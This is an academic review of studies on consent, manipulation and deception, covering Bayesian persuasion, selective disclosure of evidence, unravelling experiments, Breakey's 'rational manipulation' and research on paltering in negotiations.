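### Being able to decide well and actually doing so

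In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) offer a possible explanation of why deceived people seem to consent. They asked whether valid consent requires an autonomous decision or only the ability to make one.

In the first experiment, a man says yes to surgery, sex or a police search. He either thinks it through according to his own values, could do so but doesn't bother, or can't. The second experiment covered only surgery and used more specific failings, such as acting on impulse, giving in to friends, not looking up important information and following a superstition. Participants also read that saying yes was the wrong choice for the man who failed to think. In the third, a hospital patient called Jessica lets her friend Sam sell her treasured bracelet to an innocent buyer called Melanie. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, that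 the person gave valid consent.

| Experiment (participants after exclusions) | Able to decide autonomously and does | Able but doesn't | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or police search (364) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with specific failings (384) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet (153) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first two experiments, being unable to decide well reduced ratings of consent, but failing to decide well despite being able to did not. In the third, failing to think did lower the ratings, perhaps because some participants doubted that a woman recovering in hospital was as clear-headed as the story claimed. The judgements about Jessica's consent also affected who people thought owned the bracelet. When she thought carefully, 81% said that it now belonged to Melanie, compared with 57% when she didn't bother to think and 21% when medication had left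 her unable to.

These results are less certain because Demaree-Cotton and Sommers excluded participants who wrongly answered questions about the stories. In the first experiment, this removed more than a third of those who read about a man who could have thought but didn't, and much smaller shares of the other groups. In the third, only about half of the 303 participants remained. Some of those excluded may have doubted that anyone so thoughtless could be fully capable.

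Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that deceived people seem to consent because they keep their ability to reason and could have checked what they heard, but they did not test this explanation on cases of deception. In their second experiment, participants rated the thoughtless man's decision as less autonomous but did not rate his consent as significantly less valid. People can therefore think that someone's consent is valid without thinking that she decided autonomously, so Sommers's earlier consent ratings should not be treated as judgements about autonomy.

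Some of Sommers's evidence bears more directly on autonomy. In the stories about sex, she also asked some participants whether the deceived person had chosen freely or agreed voluntarily, and the results were similar.

### When someone arranges the situation on purpose

Sommers's deceivers all lie, so her experiments do not compare lies with honest mistakes. Phillips and Shaw compared plans with accidents in *Manipulating morality*, but they asked about blame and did not use false beliefs. In their main story, a government destroys its own country's food stores, and a group of hungry workers hear that a nearby village has plenty of food, raid it and kill people. In one version the government planned the raid, and in the other it caused the shortage by accident. In both, the workers are equally hungry and know nothing about any plan.

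The 78 participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid (an average rating of 4.35) than when it had not (5.32). In another experiment, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid, but the workers attacked either the intended village or a different one. Participants blamed them slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 against 4.27).

To find out why, Phillips and Shaw had 300 people read one of four stories in their last experiment. Participants again blamed the person who did the harm less when someone else had planned it (4.20 against 5.15). They were also more inclined to say that the planner had made that person do it, but they did not think the situation itself had a stronger influence. It seems that when an action fits someone else's plan, people see the person who performs it as under the planner's control, even if the plan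 puts no extra pressure on her.

This is the pattern we would expect on Taylor's view. It conflicts with Renzo's judgement that Bianca is equally responsible for killing Clint whether Al's lie or odd lighting misled her. But the workers are not mistaken about anything that bears on their decision, so the experiments can't show how people would judge Bianca. And less blame doesn't have to mean less autonomy. Phillips and Shaw also suggest that people may think about events in terms of purposes when the outcome matches someone's plan. If that is only a habit of thought, it is little evidence about whether the workers really had less control.

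Chandra Sripada proposed in 2012 that manipulated people seem unfree partly because they act on corrupted information. His statistical analysis of people's judgements supported this and a second factor, that manipulation makes people act against their deepest values. On this explanation, manipulation makes a person seem unfree because of the damage it does to her mind, so an accident that did the same damage should make her seem just as unfree. But Gunnar Björnsson later found that these factors did not explain most of the effect of manipulation on judgements of responsibility.

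Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments to find out which features of manipulation most affect judgments of responsibility. Their results suggest that people hold the target of manipulation least responsible when the manipulator bypasses her mental states. The strict view also treats bypassing as special, but if other kinds of manipulation also reduce responsibility, only less, that would suggest a difference of degree rather than a sharp line.

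### What such judgements can settle

Sommers says that surveys show what people think, which may not be what is morally right. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a University of Oxford talk, defends the stronger claim that the ordinary concept of valid consent is relevant to ethical theories of consent. This seems right at least where a theory relies on what people find obvious. Taylor, for example, starts from the intuition that the man who believes his doctor's lie does not take the drug autonomously. Many of Sommers's participants described deceived people as making their own choices, so Taylor can't assume that everyone shares his intuition.

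Surveys are less useful against Mele's argument, which depends on the difference between what a person does knowingly and unknowingly. Someone who says the investor "made her own choice" may mean only that she decided to hand over the cheque, and Mele can agree with that. To find out whether people disagree with him, a researcher would have to ask separately whether she chose to hand over the cheque and whether she chose to give her money to a swindler.

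To better test the difference between an accident and a lie, researchers could give people two versions of the surgeon's case, one with the misprint and one with the lie. They would ask separately whether the decision was the patient's own, whether she consented, and whether the surgeon acted wrongly. If people said the decision was less her own after the lie, they would be agreeing with Taylor that another person's intentions can reduce her autonomy. They might still be wrong, because their anger at the surgeon could affect their view of the patient.

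## How far selected evidence can move a careful reasoner

Someone who chooses which facts a person sees can change her mind without telling her anything false. It would be easy to say what is wrong with this if it worked only on people who reason badly or don't know that someone is choosing the facts. Economists have tested whether it works only on such people, using models of a target who never makes a logical error and experiments on real people, who sometimes make them.

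### Ten studies

Suppose researchers run ten independent studies of whether a drug works. A favourable result is twice as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, and an unfavourable result is twice as likely if it doesn't. Five studies give favourable results and five give unfavourable ones.

Bayes' rule tells a reader exactly how much such results should change her belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, writes the rule in a form equivalent to this:

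odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Each favourable study therefore doubles the odds that the drug works, and each unfavourable one halves them. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all ten studies, five favourable and five unfavourable, ends at even odds because the doublings and halvings cancel. But if an influencer shows her only the five favourable studies, and she thinks there are no others, she doubles the odds five times and reaches 32 to 1, or about 97%. He could have brought her down to about 3% by showing her only the five unfavourable ones.

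She has applied the rule correctly, but she thinks that five studies out of five were favourable, when in fact someone picked the five favourable ones from ten. A reader who knows that the researchers ran ten studies, and that she is seeing every favourable one, can infer that the other five were not favourable and return to even odds without reading them.

Even partial knowledge of the filter helps the reader a great deal. Suppose she knows that she would see only favourable studies, and thinks it equally likely that the researchers ran five or ten. If the drug doesn't work, the chance of five favourable results in five studies is less than half a percent, while the chance of exactly five in ten is about 14%. In that case, the five results she sees are much more likely to have been selected from ten studies than to be the only five run. If the drug does work, the two chances are about equal,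 at 13% and 14%. Combining these figures gives odds of about 1.9 to 1 that the drug works, or a probability of 66%. She is still too confident, but much less so than a reader who doesn't suspect a filter.

### The prosecutor and the judge

So a reader who knows everything about this filter is immune to it. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selection can work even on someone who knows exactly what the influencer is doing.

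In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, guilty or not. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and in the example she convicts.) Before the investigation, she and the prosecutor both put the chance at 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the results in full. The judge knows what he has ordered and why.

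If he orders no tests, she always acquits. If he orders a test that reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He can get more convictions with a less accurate test. Suppose, for illustration, that the culprit left blood at the scene, and that three people in seven have blood of that type. The prosecutor orders a blood-type test and not a DNA test. Among 100 defendants, the results would on average be:

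| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type matches | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
| Blood type doesn't match | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

No other test would get the prosecutor more convictions. The judge will convict defendants with a given result only if at least half of them are guilty, so with 30 guilty defendants there can be at most 60 convictions. The best test therefore reports a match for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a 3/7 chance if he is innocent, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, from 3:7 to 1:1.

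### Why the average belief stays at 0.3

The prosecutor cannot raise the judge's belief in guilt on average, because 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty however a test groups them. In the table, 60 defendants have a 0.5 chance of guilt and 40 have a zero chance, so the average is 0.3. The same holds for any test the judge understands, because if she expected a test to make her more confident of guilt on average, she would already have reason to be more confident.

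Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so for any set of beliefs that averages 0.3, some test would produce it. The prosecutor can benefit from choosing the test because the judge's verdict changes only at 0.5. He gains a conviction when her belief rises to 0.5 and loses nothing when it falls to 0, because she would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the chance of guilt, and he wanted the largest fines, no test would help him, because the average fine would always be the same. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that he also can't gain if she starts at 0.5 or higher, because she already convicts.

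The judge gets no benefit from the blood test, though a DNA test might have made her right every time. Without the blood test, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is still right about 70 defendants, 40 innocent and 30 guilty. The test replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, and she considers these equally bad.

### Why the prosecutor must commit himself

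These results depend on the prosecutor committing himself in advance to the test and to reporting its result honestly. If he could announce whatever he liked, he would announce a match every time, the judge would expect him to, and she would learn nothing from his announcement. Economists call this "cheap talk". *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that the judge then ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. The rule that stops him from lying therefore gains him 60 convictions in every 100 cases.

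The prosecutor would not order further tests even if no rule stopped him. After a match, a DNA test could only lose him the conviction. After a mismatch, further testing could not help him because the judge is already certain that the defendant is innocent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several real cases that come close to their assumption. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Registration would protect the reader of the ten studies, who could look up how many there were. But a company could still act like the prosecutor by openly registering a trial designed to be uninformative about a side effect.

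Few influencers can commit themselves this firmly, so the model describes an upper limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other rules of communication would let the sender gain more. So against a judge who reasons this well, the prosecutor could not get more than 60% of defendants convicted by argument, silence, lies or any other use of information.

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested in a laboratory how people respond to commitment. Participants broadly behaved as the theory predicts, but some senders showed what Fréchette and colleagues call "commitment blindness". These senders revealed more than predicted when the receiver could verify what they said, and less when she couldn't.

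### How scepticism forces disclosure

The prosecutor gains by ensuring that nobody learns certain facts. Milgrom argues that an influencer who already has the facts is in a weaker position if the target can check what he tells her. He imagines a salesman who may withhold information about his product but can't misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws.

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the salesman can prove the number if he chooses. If buyers learned nothing from silence, they would expect a 3, so a salesman with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it. Silence then means 3 or less, with an average of 2, so a salesman with a 3 should show his number too. That leaves 1 and 2, so a salesman with a 2 shows his, and a buyer can assume that anyone who stays silent has a 1. Economists call this process "unravelling".

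Milgrom's general proof relies on the same fact about averages as the prosecutor's case. The salesman could always disclose everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. Her estimates are also right on average, because she understands how he chooses his reports. If they are never too low and are right on average, they are never too high, so he has concealed nothing that matters to her.

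By the same reasoning, the prosecutor needs less commitment than he seems to. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he could be free to conceal his test result, as long as the judge knew which test he had ordered and could verify anything he did report. If he said nothing, she would infer that the blood type didn't match.

Milgrom admits that his result requires a great deal of the buyer. She has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so to notice when the salesman is holding something back. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) cites later theoretical work showing that unravelling can fail if disclosure is costly or if the buyer isn't sure that the seller has any information. The surgeon's patient is often unsure in this way. If she doesn't know that anyone has counted how many people have lasting pain after the operation, she can infer very little from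 the surgeon's silence about pain.

Unravelling also fails when the buyer has time for only some of the facts. Milgrom shows that the salesman may then report the most favourable ones, while the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has shown her. Suppose the reader of the ten studies knows that the influencer could show her only five and chose the most favourable. If all five are favourable, she can infer only that at least five of the ten were. This is about 4.3 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so her odds that it works rise from even to about 4.3 to 1. She has responded correctly to what she knows, but seeing all ten studies would have left her at even odds.

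### Experiments on silence

Unravelling depends on people treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they do. A sender privately learned a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders did better when the guess was high, and receivers did better when it was accurate.

Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. This was mostly sensible, because many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld a number, and senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average. Receivers showed this lack of scepticism when participants did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. In a version with feedback, participants moved towards full disclosure as they learned.

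Farina and Leccese ran a similar game with numbers from 1 to 5. Senders revealed their number 57.2% of the time overall, but only 16.5% of the time when it was a 1 or a 2. If each number came up equally often, more than three quarters of the hidden numbers were 1s and 2s. Yet receivers who saw no number guessed close to 3 on average, as if senders had hidden numbers at random.

Farina and Leccese then gave senders two numbers and let them reveal either or both, thinking that a receiver who saw only one would find it easier to guess why the other was hidden. Senders evidently thought so too, because they expected more scepticism and revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s. But receivers were no more sceptical than before, and their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3.

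Overly trusting receivers only partly explain why senders withhold information. Farina and Leccese mention an experiment by Benndorf and colleagues in which the receiver was a computer, which could not be too trusting, and some senders still withheld their information.

### An experiment on choosing the best evidence

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the ten-studies example. The participants were 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In the experiment, an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. Its balls carry letters from A to D, and 45% of the balls in the red urn are As, compared with 10% in the yellow one. The sender sees the urn's colour and a random draw of balls, and may show some of them to the receiver. The receiver then states how likely the urn is to be red, from 0 to 1. Senders earn more the higher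 this number is, and receivers earn more, on average, when it is accurate.

Farina and colleagues varied how many balls the sender drew and how many he could show, and told both players these numbers. If the sender draws one ball and shows an A, the receiver should put the chance that the urn is red at 0.82. If he draws ten and always shows the best one, an A should raise her estimate only to about 0.6, since even the yellow urn gives him at least one A about 65% of the time. If he draws fifty, he almost certainly has an A whichever urn he drew from, so her estimate should stay at about 0.5.

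Participants' average guess after seeing a single A was 0.82 when the sender had drawn one ball and 0.64 when he had drawn fifty. They understood that an A picked from fifty balls was weaker evidence, but they didn't lower their guesses far enough.

The next table compares receivers' guesses with those of an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule and knows how senders actually behaved. The correlations measure how closely guesses followed the true colour, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The last column shows by how many percentage points receivers overestimated the chance of red.

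| Balls drawn | Most the sender could show | Correlation for ideal reader | Correlation for participants | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

Receivers overestimated in every version, although the result for three balls out of ten was only marginally significant. These results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, and receivers saw the urn's colour and all the sender's balls after each round. Feedback therefore doesn't seem to correct this error as reliably as it corrects misplaced trust in senders who stay silent.

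Selection did not always leave the ideal reader worse off. She would have learned more from three balls chosen out of ten than from three balls shown without selection. A sender who draws ten balls has three As to show about 90% of the time if the urn is red, but only about 7% of the time if it is yellow. Seeing three As therefore points to the red urn, and seeing fewer points to the yellow one. A sender who draws fifty balls has three As about 89% of the time even from the yellow urn, so the reader learns very little from seeing them.

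Not all senders showed their best balls. When they could show three out of fifty, 17% of them were what Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, although this reduced their average earnings from about 65 points to 51. They are the main reason an ideal reader could have learned as much as she did from a draw of fifty. If every sender had shown his best ball out of fifty, her correlation would have been only 0.06, compared with 0.38 in the table.

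Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern of receivers' errors by supposing that some receivers reason correctly and others take whatever they see at face value. When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they often left some out, and receivers who saw no balls overestimated by 10 to 15 points. Receivers' errors about hand-picked balls were similar in size. But senders who had drawn many balls hardly ever left a space empty, because they nearly always had something good to show. Requiring them to fill every space would therefore have had almost no effect, whereas showing more of the balls would help an ideal receiver.

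### Who is circumvented

An influencer shows a reader five of ten studies, and she thinks she has seen them all. On the strict view, he hasn't circumvented her agency, because the five studies are real, she can assess them, and she could ask whether there were more. On the hidden-influence view he has, because she doesn't know that anyone has filtered what she sees. On the Kantian view he has if he picked the studies to make her more confident than all ten would justify. His plan then depends on her reasoning carefully from the five without knowing how he chose them, so she has no chance to agree to it. This doesn't settle whether he has also deceived her, since he has said nothing about the other five.

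Milgrom's salesman does not circumvent the buyer's agency on any of the three views. He would have preferred to hide the bad news, but her scepticism gives him a reason to tell her everything, so she decides knowing all the facts.

The judge's case is more difficult. On the strict view, the prosecutor doesn't circumvent her agency, because she weighs the blood test and decides for herself. On the hidden-influence view, he doesn't either, because he has hidden neither his aim nor his method. Economists call what he does persuasion, which Kamenica (2019) defines as influencing behaviour by providing information. It differs from rational persuasion only in that the prosecutor doesn't give the judge the best evidence he could have obtained.

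A Kantian could object to this. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's effort to do what she has reason to do. The judge is trying to acquit the innocent, and the prosecutor chose the blood test over the DNA test because the blood test would lead the judge to convict some of them. A Kantian could also cite Korsgaard, who requires that a person have some power over what is being done with her, since the judge can't order a DNA test herself.

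But the prosecutor doesn't seem to have misused her reasoning. She gives a match exactly the weight it deserves, so he hasn't disguised a bad reason as a good one. She could agree to take part, because she knows what he is doing and can acquit whenever she thinks she should. She makes no more mistakes than she would with no investigation. Her strongest complaint is that he could have obtained better evidence and had a duty to do so. A Kantian can condemn him for that without saying he circumvented her agency.

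If this is right, one can steer a person's decisions without circumventing her agency. The prosecutor raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%, even though the judge reasons perfectly, hears nothing false, and knows how he chose the evidence. He controls what gets investigated, but she still decides what to conclude from the results. Anyone who thinks he does circumvent her agency needs a test that doesn't depend on falsehood, secrecy or faulty reasoning. One possible test is whether he gave her the evidence she would have chosen for herself. But a defence lawyer who calls only helpful witnesses would also fail that test, and few people think defence lawyers circumvent judges' agency.

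Most people who meet selected evidence probably resemble Farina and colleagues' receivers more than the judge or the unsuspecting reader. They know that advertisers and campaigners choose favourable facts, but they don't discount those facts enough. On both the strict view and the hidden-influence view, they decide for themselves, since nobody has concealed the selection from them. On the Kantian view, it matters what the influencer relies on. An advertiser who shows a product's best features and expects customers to allow for this treats them much as the prosecutor treats the judge. An advertiser who has measured how far customers fail to allow for it, and chooses his facts accordingly, is using an error in their reasoning, even if he did nothing to cause it.

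## Whether withholding facts and misleading with truths count as deception

Someone who shows a reader five favourable studies out of ten and doesn't mention the rest has told her nothing false. He has deceived her only if silence can count as deception. The question is harder when he has good motives and sincerely thinks the missing facts would mislead her.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position, because she thinks he would be wrong to do so. Everything she does tell him is accurate and relevant, and she believes her own conclusion. Breakey argues that she still manipulates Bob, and wrongs him by doing so.

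### Leaving out facts that might mislead

Breakey calls what Anna does "rational manipulation". It has five conditions, all of them necessary:

1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of some claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of accurate information, or an argument, that he might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, because she is concerned that it could mislead him into rejecting the claim.
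5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave out such things.

If Anna skipped the facts only to avoid wasting time on a distraction, and didn't mind what Bob concluded, she would not meet the first condition. The fourth condition allows her to put her best evidence first, but not to hide the awkward facts in small print. It also excuses her if she has time for only her most important points, though less so in a long conversation, when she has plenty of chances to bring up the rest.

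Most of the exceptions come from the fifth condition. Judges tell jurors that the rules keep some evidence from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Listeners know that politicians and salespeople are promoting something, and that people in a heated quarrel want to win. Students don't expect a science teacher to present the case for a conspiracy theory. In each case, the listener can allow for what is missing or look for it elsewhere. Breakey also exempts evidence the listener already has, since the listener could bring it up himself.

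Noggle's 1996 theory defines manipulation by the influencer's own standard, which leads to a different conclusion about Anna. She thinks the facts about fetal development are irrelevant, so by that standard she is helping Bob to reason well. Breakey's third condition depends instead on what Bob would find relevant. This seems the better test of whether Bob has a complaint, because he is the one making up his mind, and because under Noggle's test a sufficiently confident persuader could hide almost anything without counting as manipulative.

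### What Bob loses if he ends up believing the truth

Breakey makes three objections to Anna's conduct, each based on a different aspect of autonomy.

- Bob has not consented to it. He presumably wants to judge all the evidence he would find relevant, and Anna's case persuades him partly because she seems to be giving him a full and frank one. If she told him what she was doing, it would stop working.
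- She disrespects him as a thinker. She expects him to reason badly about the facts, so she does that part of the reasoning for him without his knowledge, when she could have shown him the facts and argued about what they prove.
- She interferes with his control of his own life. His later choices will rest on a belief that she arranged for him to have. Many people also value working things out for themselves, and not just for the sake of getting the right answer.

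The obvious reply is that, if Anna is right, Bob has gained a true belief he would otherwise have missed, and he and other people may be better off for it. Breakey answers that good results don't normally justify overriding someone's consent and autonomy, except perhaps in rare emergencies with very high stakes. This answer alone won't persuade anyone who doubts that Anna has overridden Bob's autonomy.

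Breakey's remarks about the quality of Bob's belief are more persuasive. Bob does not understand the full case for or against what he believes. If he later comes across the facts Anna withheld, he will have no answer to them, and he may give up a true belief and stop trusting her as well. Whatever weakness in his reasoning worried her is still there, because she gave him no chance to make the mistake and learn from it. He may also be more confident than he would be if he had seen everything, as in the example of the ten studies. And Anna may be wrong, in which case she has deprived herself of Bob's objections. People tend to overestimate how rational they are, so those who feel sure that others need protecting from the evidence are often mistaken.

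These points matter in public debates about science. In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John argued that climate scientists should sometimes conceal how science works. In his view, excluding some data sets is a normal part of research, but laypeople have a false, idealised picture of science and lose confidence in true findings when they learn of such practices. He cites the "climategate" controversy as an example. Breakey objects that such concealment would be rational manipulation by a whole profession. It also seems unlikely to work on John's own terms, since it leaves the false picture in place and the next leak could reduce public confidence again.

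It is less clear that Anna deceives Bob. She thinks the belief she has given him about abortion is true, so she hasn't tried to give him a false one. If she deceives him at all, it is about how complete her case is, and she has never said it is complete.

### Causing a false belief without deceiving anyone

In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2017) argues that the usual definition of deception, intentionally causing a false belief, is too broad. He holds that a deceiver has to convince the target of a falsehood, which means communicating something false that she accepts and bases her belief on. In his view, anyone who causes a false belief in some other way manipulates her but does not deceive her.

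One of Cohen's examples is a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue, knowing that people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. In another, a homeowner makes the house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. A colour or a smell is neither true nor false, the pills had to be some colour, and the buyer can keep the smell. Cohen distinguishes this sort of manipulation from deception by how the error arises. A deceiver gives false information to someone whose judgment is working normally, while this sort of manipulator makes the person's judgment work less well.

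Most misleading truths still count as deception for Cohen, because he includes what a competent listener would take the words to imply. A surgeon who answers a question about pain by saying that most people go home within a week implies something false, and so deceives the patient. But according to Cohen, a doctor who gives a patient so much accurate detail that she misunderstands has only manipulated her, not deceived her.

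The examples of the pills and the pine scent are convincing. They also fit the refined definition of deception, which requires a deceiver to produce evidence for the false belief, since the colour of a pill is hardly evidence of its strength. Other parts of the account are harder to accept.

One difficulty arises when a doctor buries a patient in detail. If he gives her sixty pages and mentions lasting pain on page 47, between the parking charges and the visiting hours, she could reasonably conclude that it is minor. The arrangement then implies something false, and by Cohen's own standard the doctor has deceived her.

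Cohen also describes a man who tells a lie so implausible that his listener doesn't believe it at first. The listener then reflects that nobody would dare to say such a thing unless it were true, and so believes it, as the liar planned. Cohen says this isn't deception, because the belief came from the listener's misjudgment of the liar's boldness and not from the false statement itself. But people believe most lies partly because they think the speaker wouldn't lie. The surgeon's patient, for example, may believe the claim about pain because she thinks no surgeon would risk a career by making it up. If relying on such a judgment rules out deception, many ordinary lies don't deceive anyone.

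Cohen concludes that deception always counts morally against an act, while manipulation often doesn't. He argues that not communicating falsehoods is a negative duty, which a person can fulfil by doing nothing, whereas making sure that someone else judges well would be a positive duty, and positive duties are weaker. But the homeowner could also avoid manipulating buyers by doing nothing, since she would only have to leave their judgment alone, not improve it. Pine scent does seem more innocent than a lie about the roof, but this may just be because buyers expect sellers to make a house pleasant and don't expect them to lie.

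Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville describe deception as purposeful, covert manipulation. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, replies with the case of Larry, who loves inventing stories and tells them to people who expect the truth, but doesn't care what effect they have. Cohen says that Larry deceives people without manipulating them, because he isn't trying to influence them. This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's earlier paper, which describes deception as intentionally convincing someone, since Larry doesn't intend to convince anyone. Cohen's grumpy man on the street corner, who claims to have no idea where the market is, is a better example because he does intend the passerby to believe him.

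### How often negotiators mislead with truths

In January 1998 an interviewer asked President Bill Clinton whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months before. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce "paltering", its name for actively using true statements to mislead.

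They surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School about three ways of misleading the other side. The table shows how many used each method in at least some of their negotiations, and how many thought they were being honest when they did.

| Method | Used in some or most negotiations | Considered honest |
|---|---|---|
| Making true but misleading statements | 52% | 32% |
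| Not correcting the other side's mistake | 57% | 23% |
| Lying | 21% | 5% |

These figures call for caution because one of the paper's five authors was Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked in May 2025 after an investigation into allegations of research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies any misconduct (Byrne, 2025, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page about where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting the data for this survey but not for the other studies. The fourth says he doesn't know. Rogers has posted the survey data online. Even if the data are sound, they record only what people on one course admitted to.

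Another study asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Some participants could choose between the truth and a lie ("This car has never had problems"), and others between the truth and a true but misleading reply, that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. They earned a dollar if the car sold. The truth gave them a 30% chance of a sale, the lie 80%, and the misleading truth only 60%. Even so, 71% of those offered the misleading truth chose it, while 55% of those offered the lie told it. Participants rated the misleading truth as much more ethical than the lie (4.05 against 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 7).

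Rogers and colleagues tested how well misleading truths work by having 80 students each sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing, and the researchers prompted each seller to ask whether the buyer planned to use it commercially. All the buyers did, but they either admitted this, lied that the land was for housing, or gave true answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, learned the truth, and rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

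| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The misleading truth worked almost as well as the lie, and sellers resented it almost as much. The two honesty ratings did not differ significantly, but with fewer than thirty sellers in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In an online version, 155 participants again judged the two kinds of buyer about equally unethical and were equally reluctant to deal with them in the future.

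### How speakers and targets judge the same words

People who mislead with truths judge their own conduct less harshly than their targets do. When 258 people imagined being either the seller or the buyer of the faulty car, the sellers rated their own misleading reply at 3.42 out of 7 for honesty and trustworthiness, and the buyers rated it at 2.49. Rogers and colleagues suggest that speakers consider whether their words were true, while targets consider whether they were left with a false impression.

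An experiment with 98 pairs of negotiators found a wider but less informative gap. Buyers told to mislead with truths rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than the sellers did (6.1 against 4.6). Much of the gap may therefore have nothing to do with paltering, and the extra gap among the palterers was only marginally significant. The comparison is also blurred because only about half of the buyers told to be honest told the truth. A fifth of them paltered, and some of these may have thought they were following their instructions.

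In the last experiment, participants judged a misleading truth less ethical when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it, even though the words and the resulting false belief were the same. A speaker who is asked directly knows what the listener wants to know and, by appearing to answer, invites her to treat the matter as settled.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

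Many people feel that misleading someone with the truth is at least a little better than lying to her. The usual argument is that a liar vouches for the false claim, while a listener misled by a true statement draws the false conclusion herself and so shares the responsibility. Cohen associates Augustine and Kant with a strong form of this view, which holds that everyone has a duty not to lie, but that saving other people from their mistaken inferences is at most a kind of help.

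Jennifer Saul argues in "Just Go Ahead and Lie" (2012) that misleading is generally no better than lying. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner with peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says that he didn't. It would be absurd to give George credit for avoiding a lie, because his aim and the effect on Frieda are the same as if he had lied.

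Saul allows that choosing to mislead rather than lie can sometimes reflect well on a person. Suppose a dying woman asks how her son is, and a visitor who knows he has just been killed answers that he was happy and healthy when they met yesterday. The visitor's choice of words may show a concern for honesty, even if misleading her is no better than lying to her.

Another weakness of the argument about shared responsibility is that listeners have to go beyond the literal meaning of what people say, or conversation would be impossible. If someone asks whether a car has had problems and hears that it started in freezing weather, she assumes the reply is relevant. The speaker is counting on that assumption, so he can hardly blame her for making it. Even a listener's carelessness doesn't excuse him, just as an unlocked door doesn't excuse a burglar. Breakey similarly argues that although Bob could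 have looked for more evidence, the victim of a lie could also have checked, and lying to her is still wrong.

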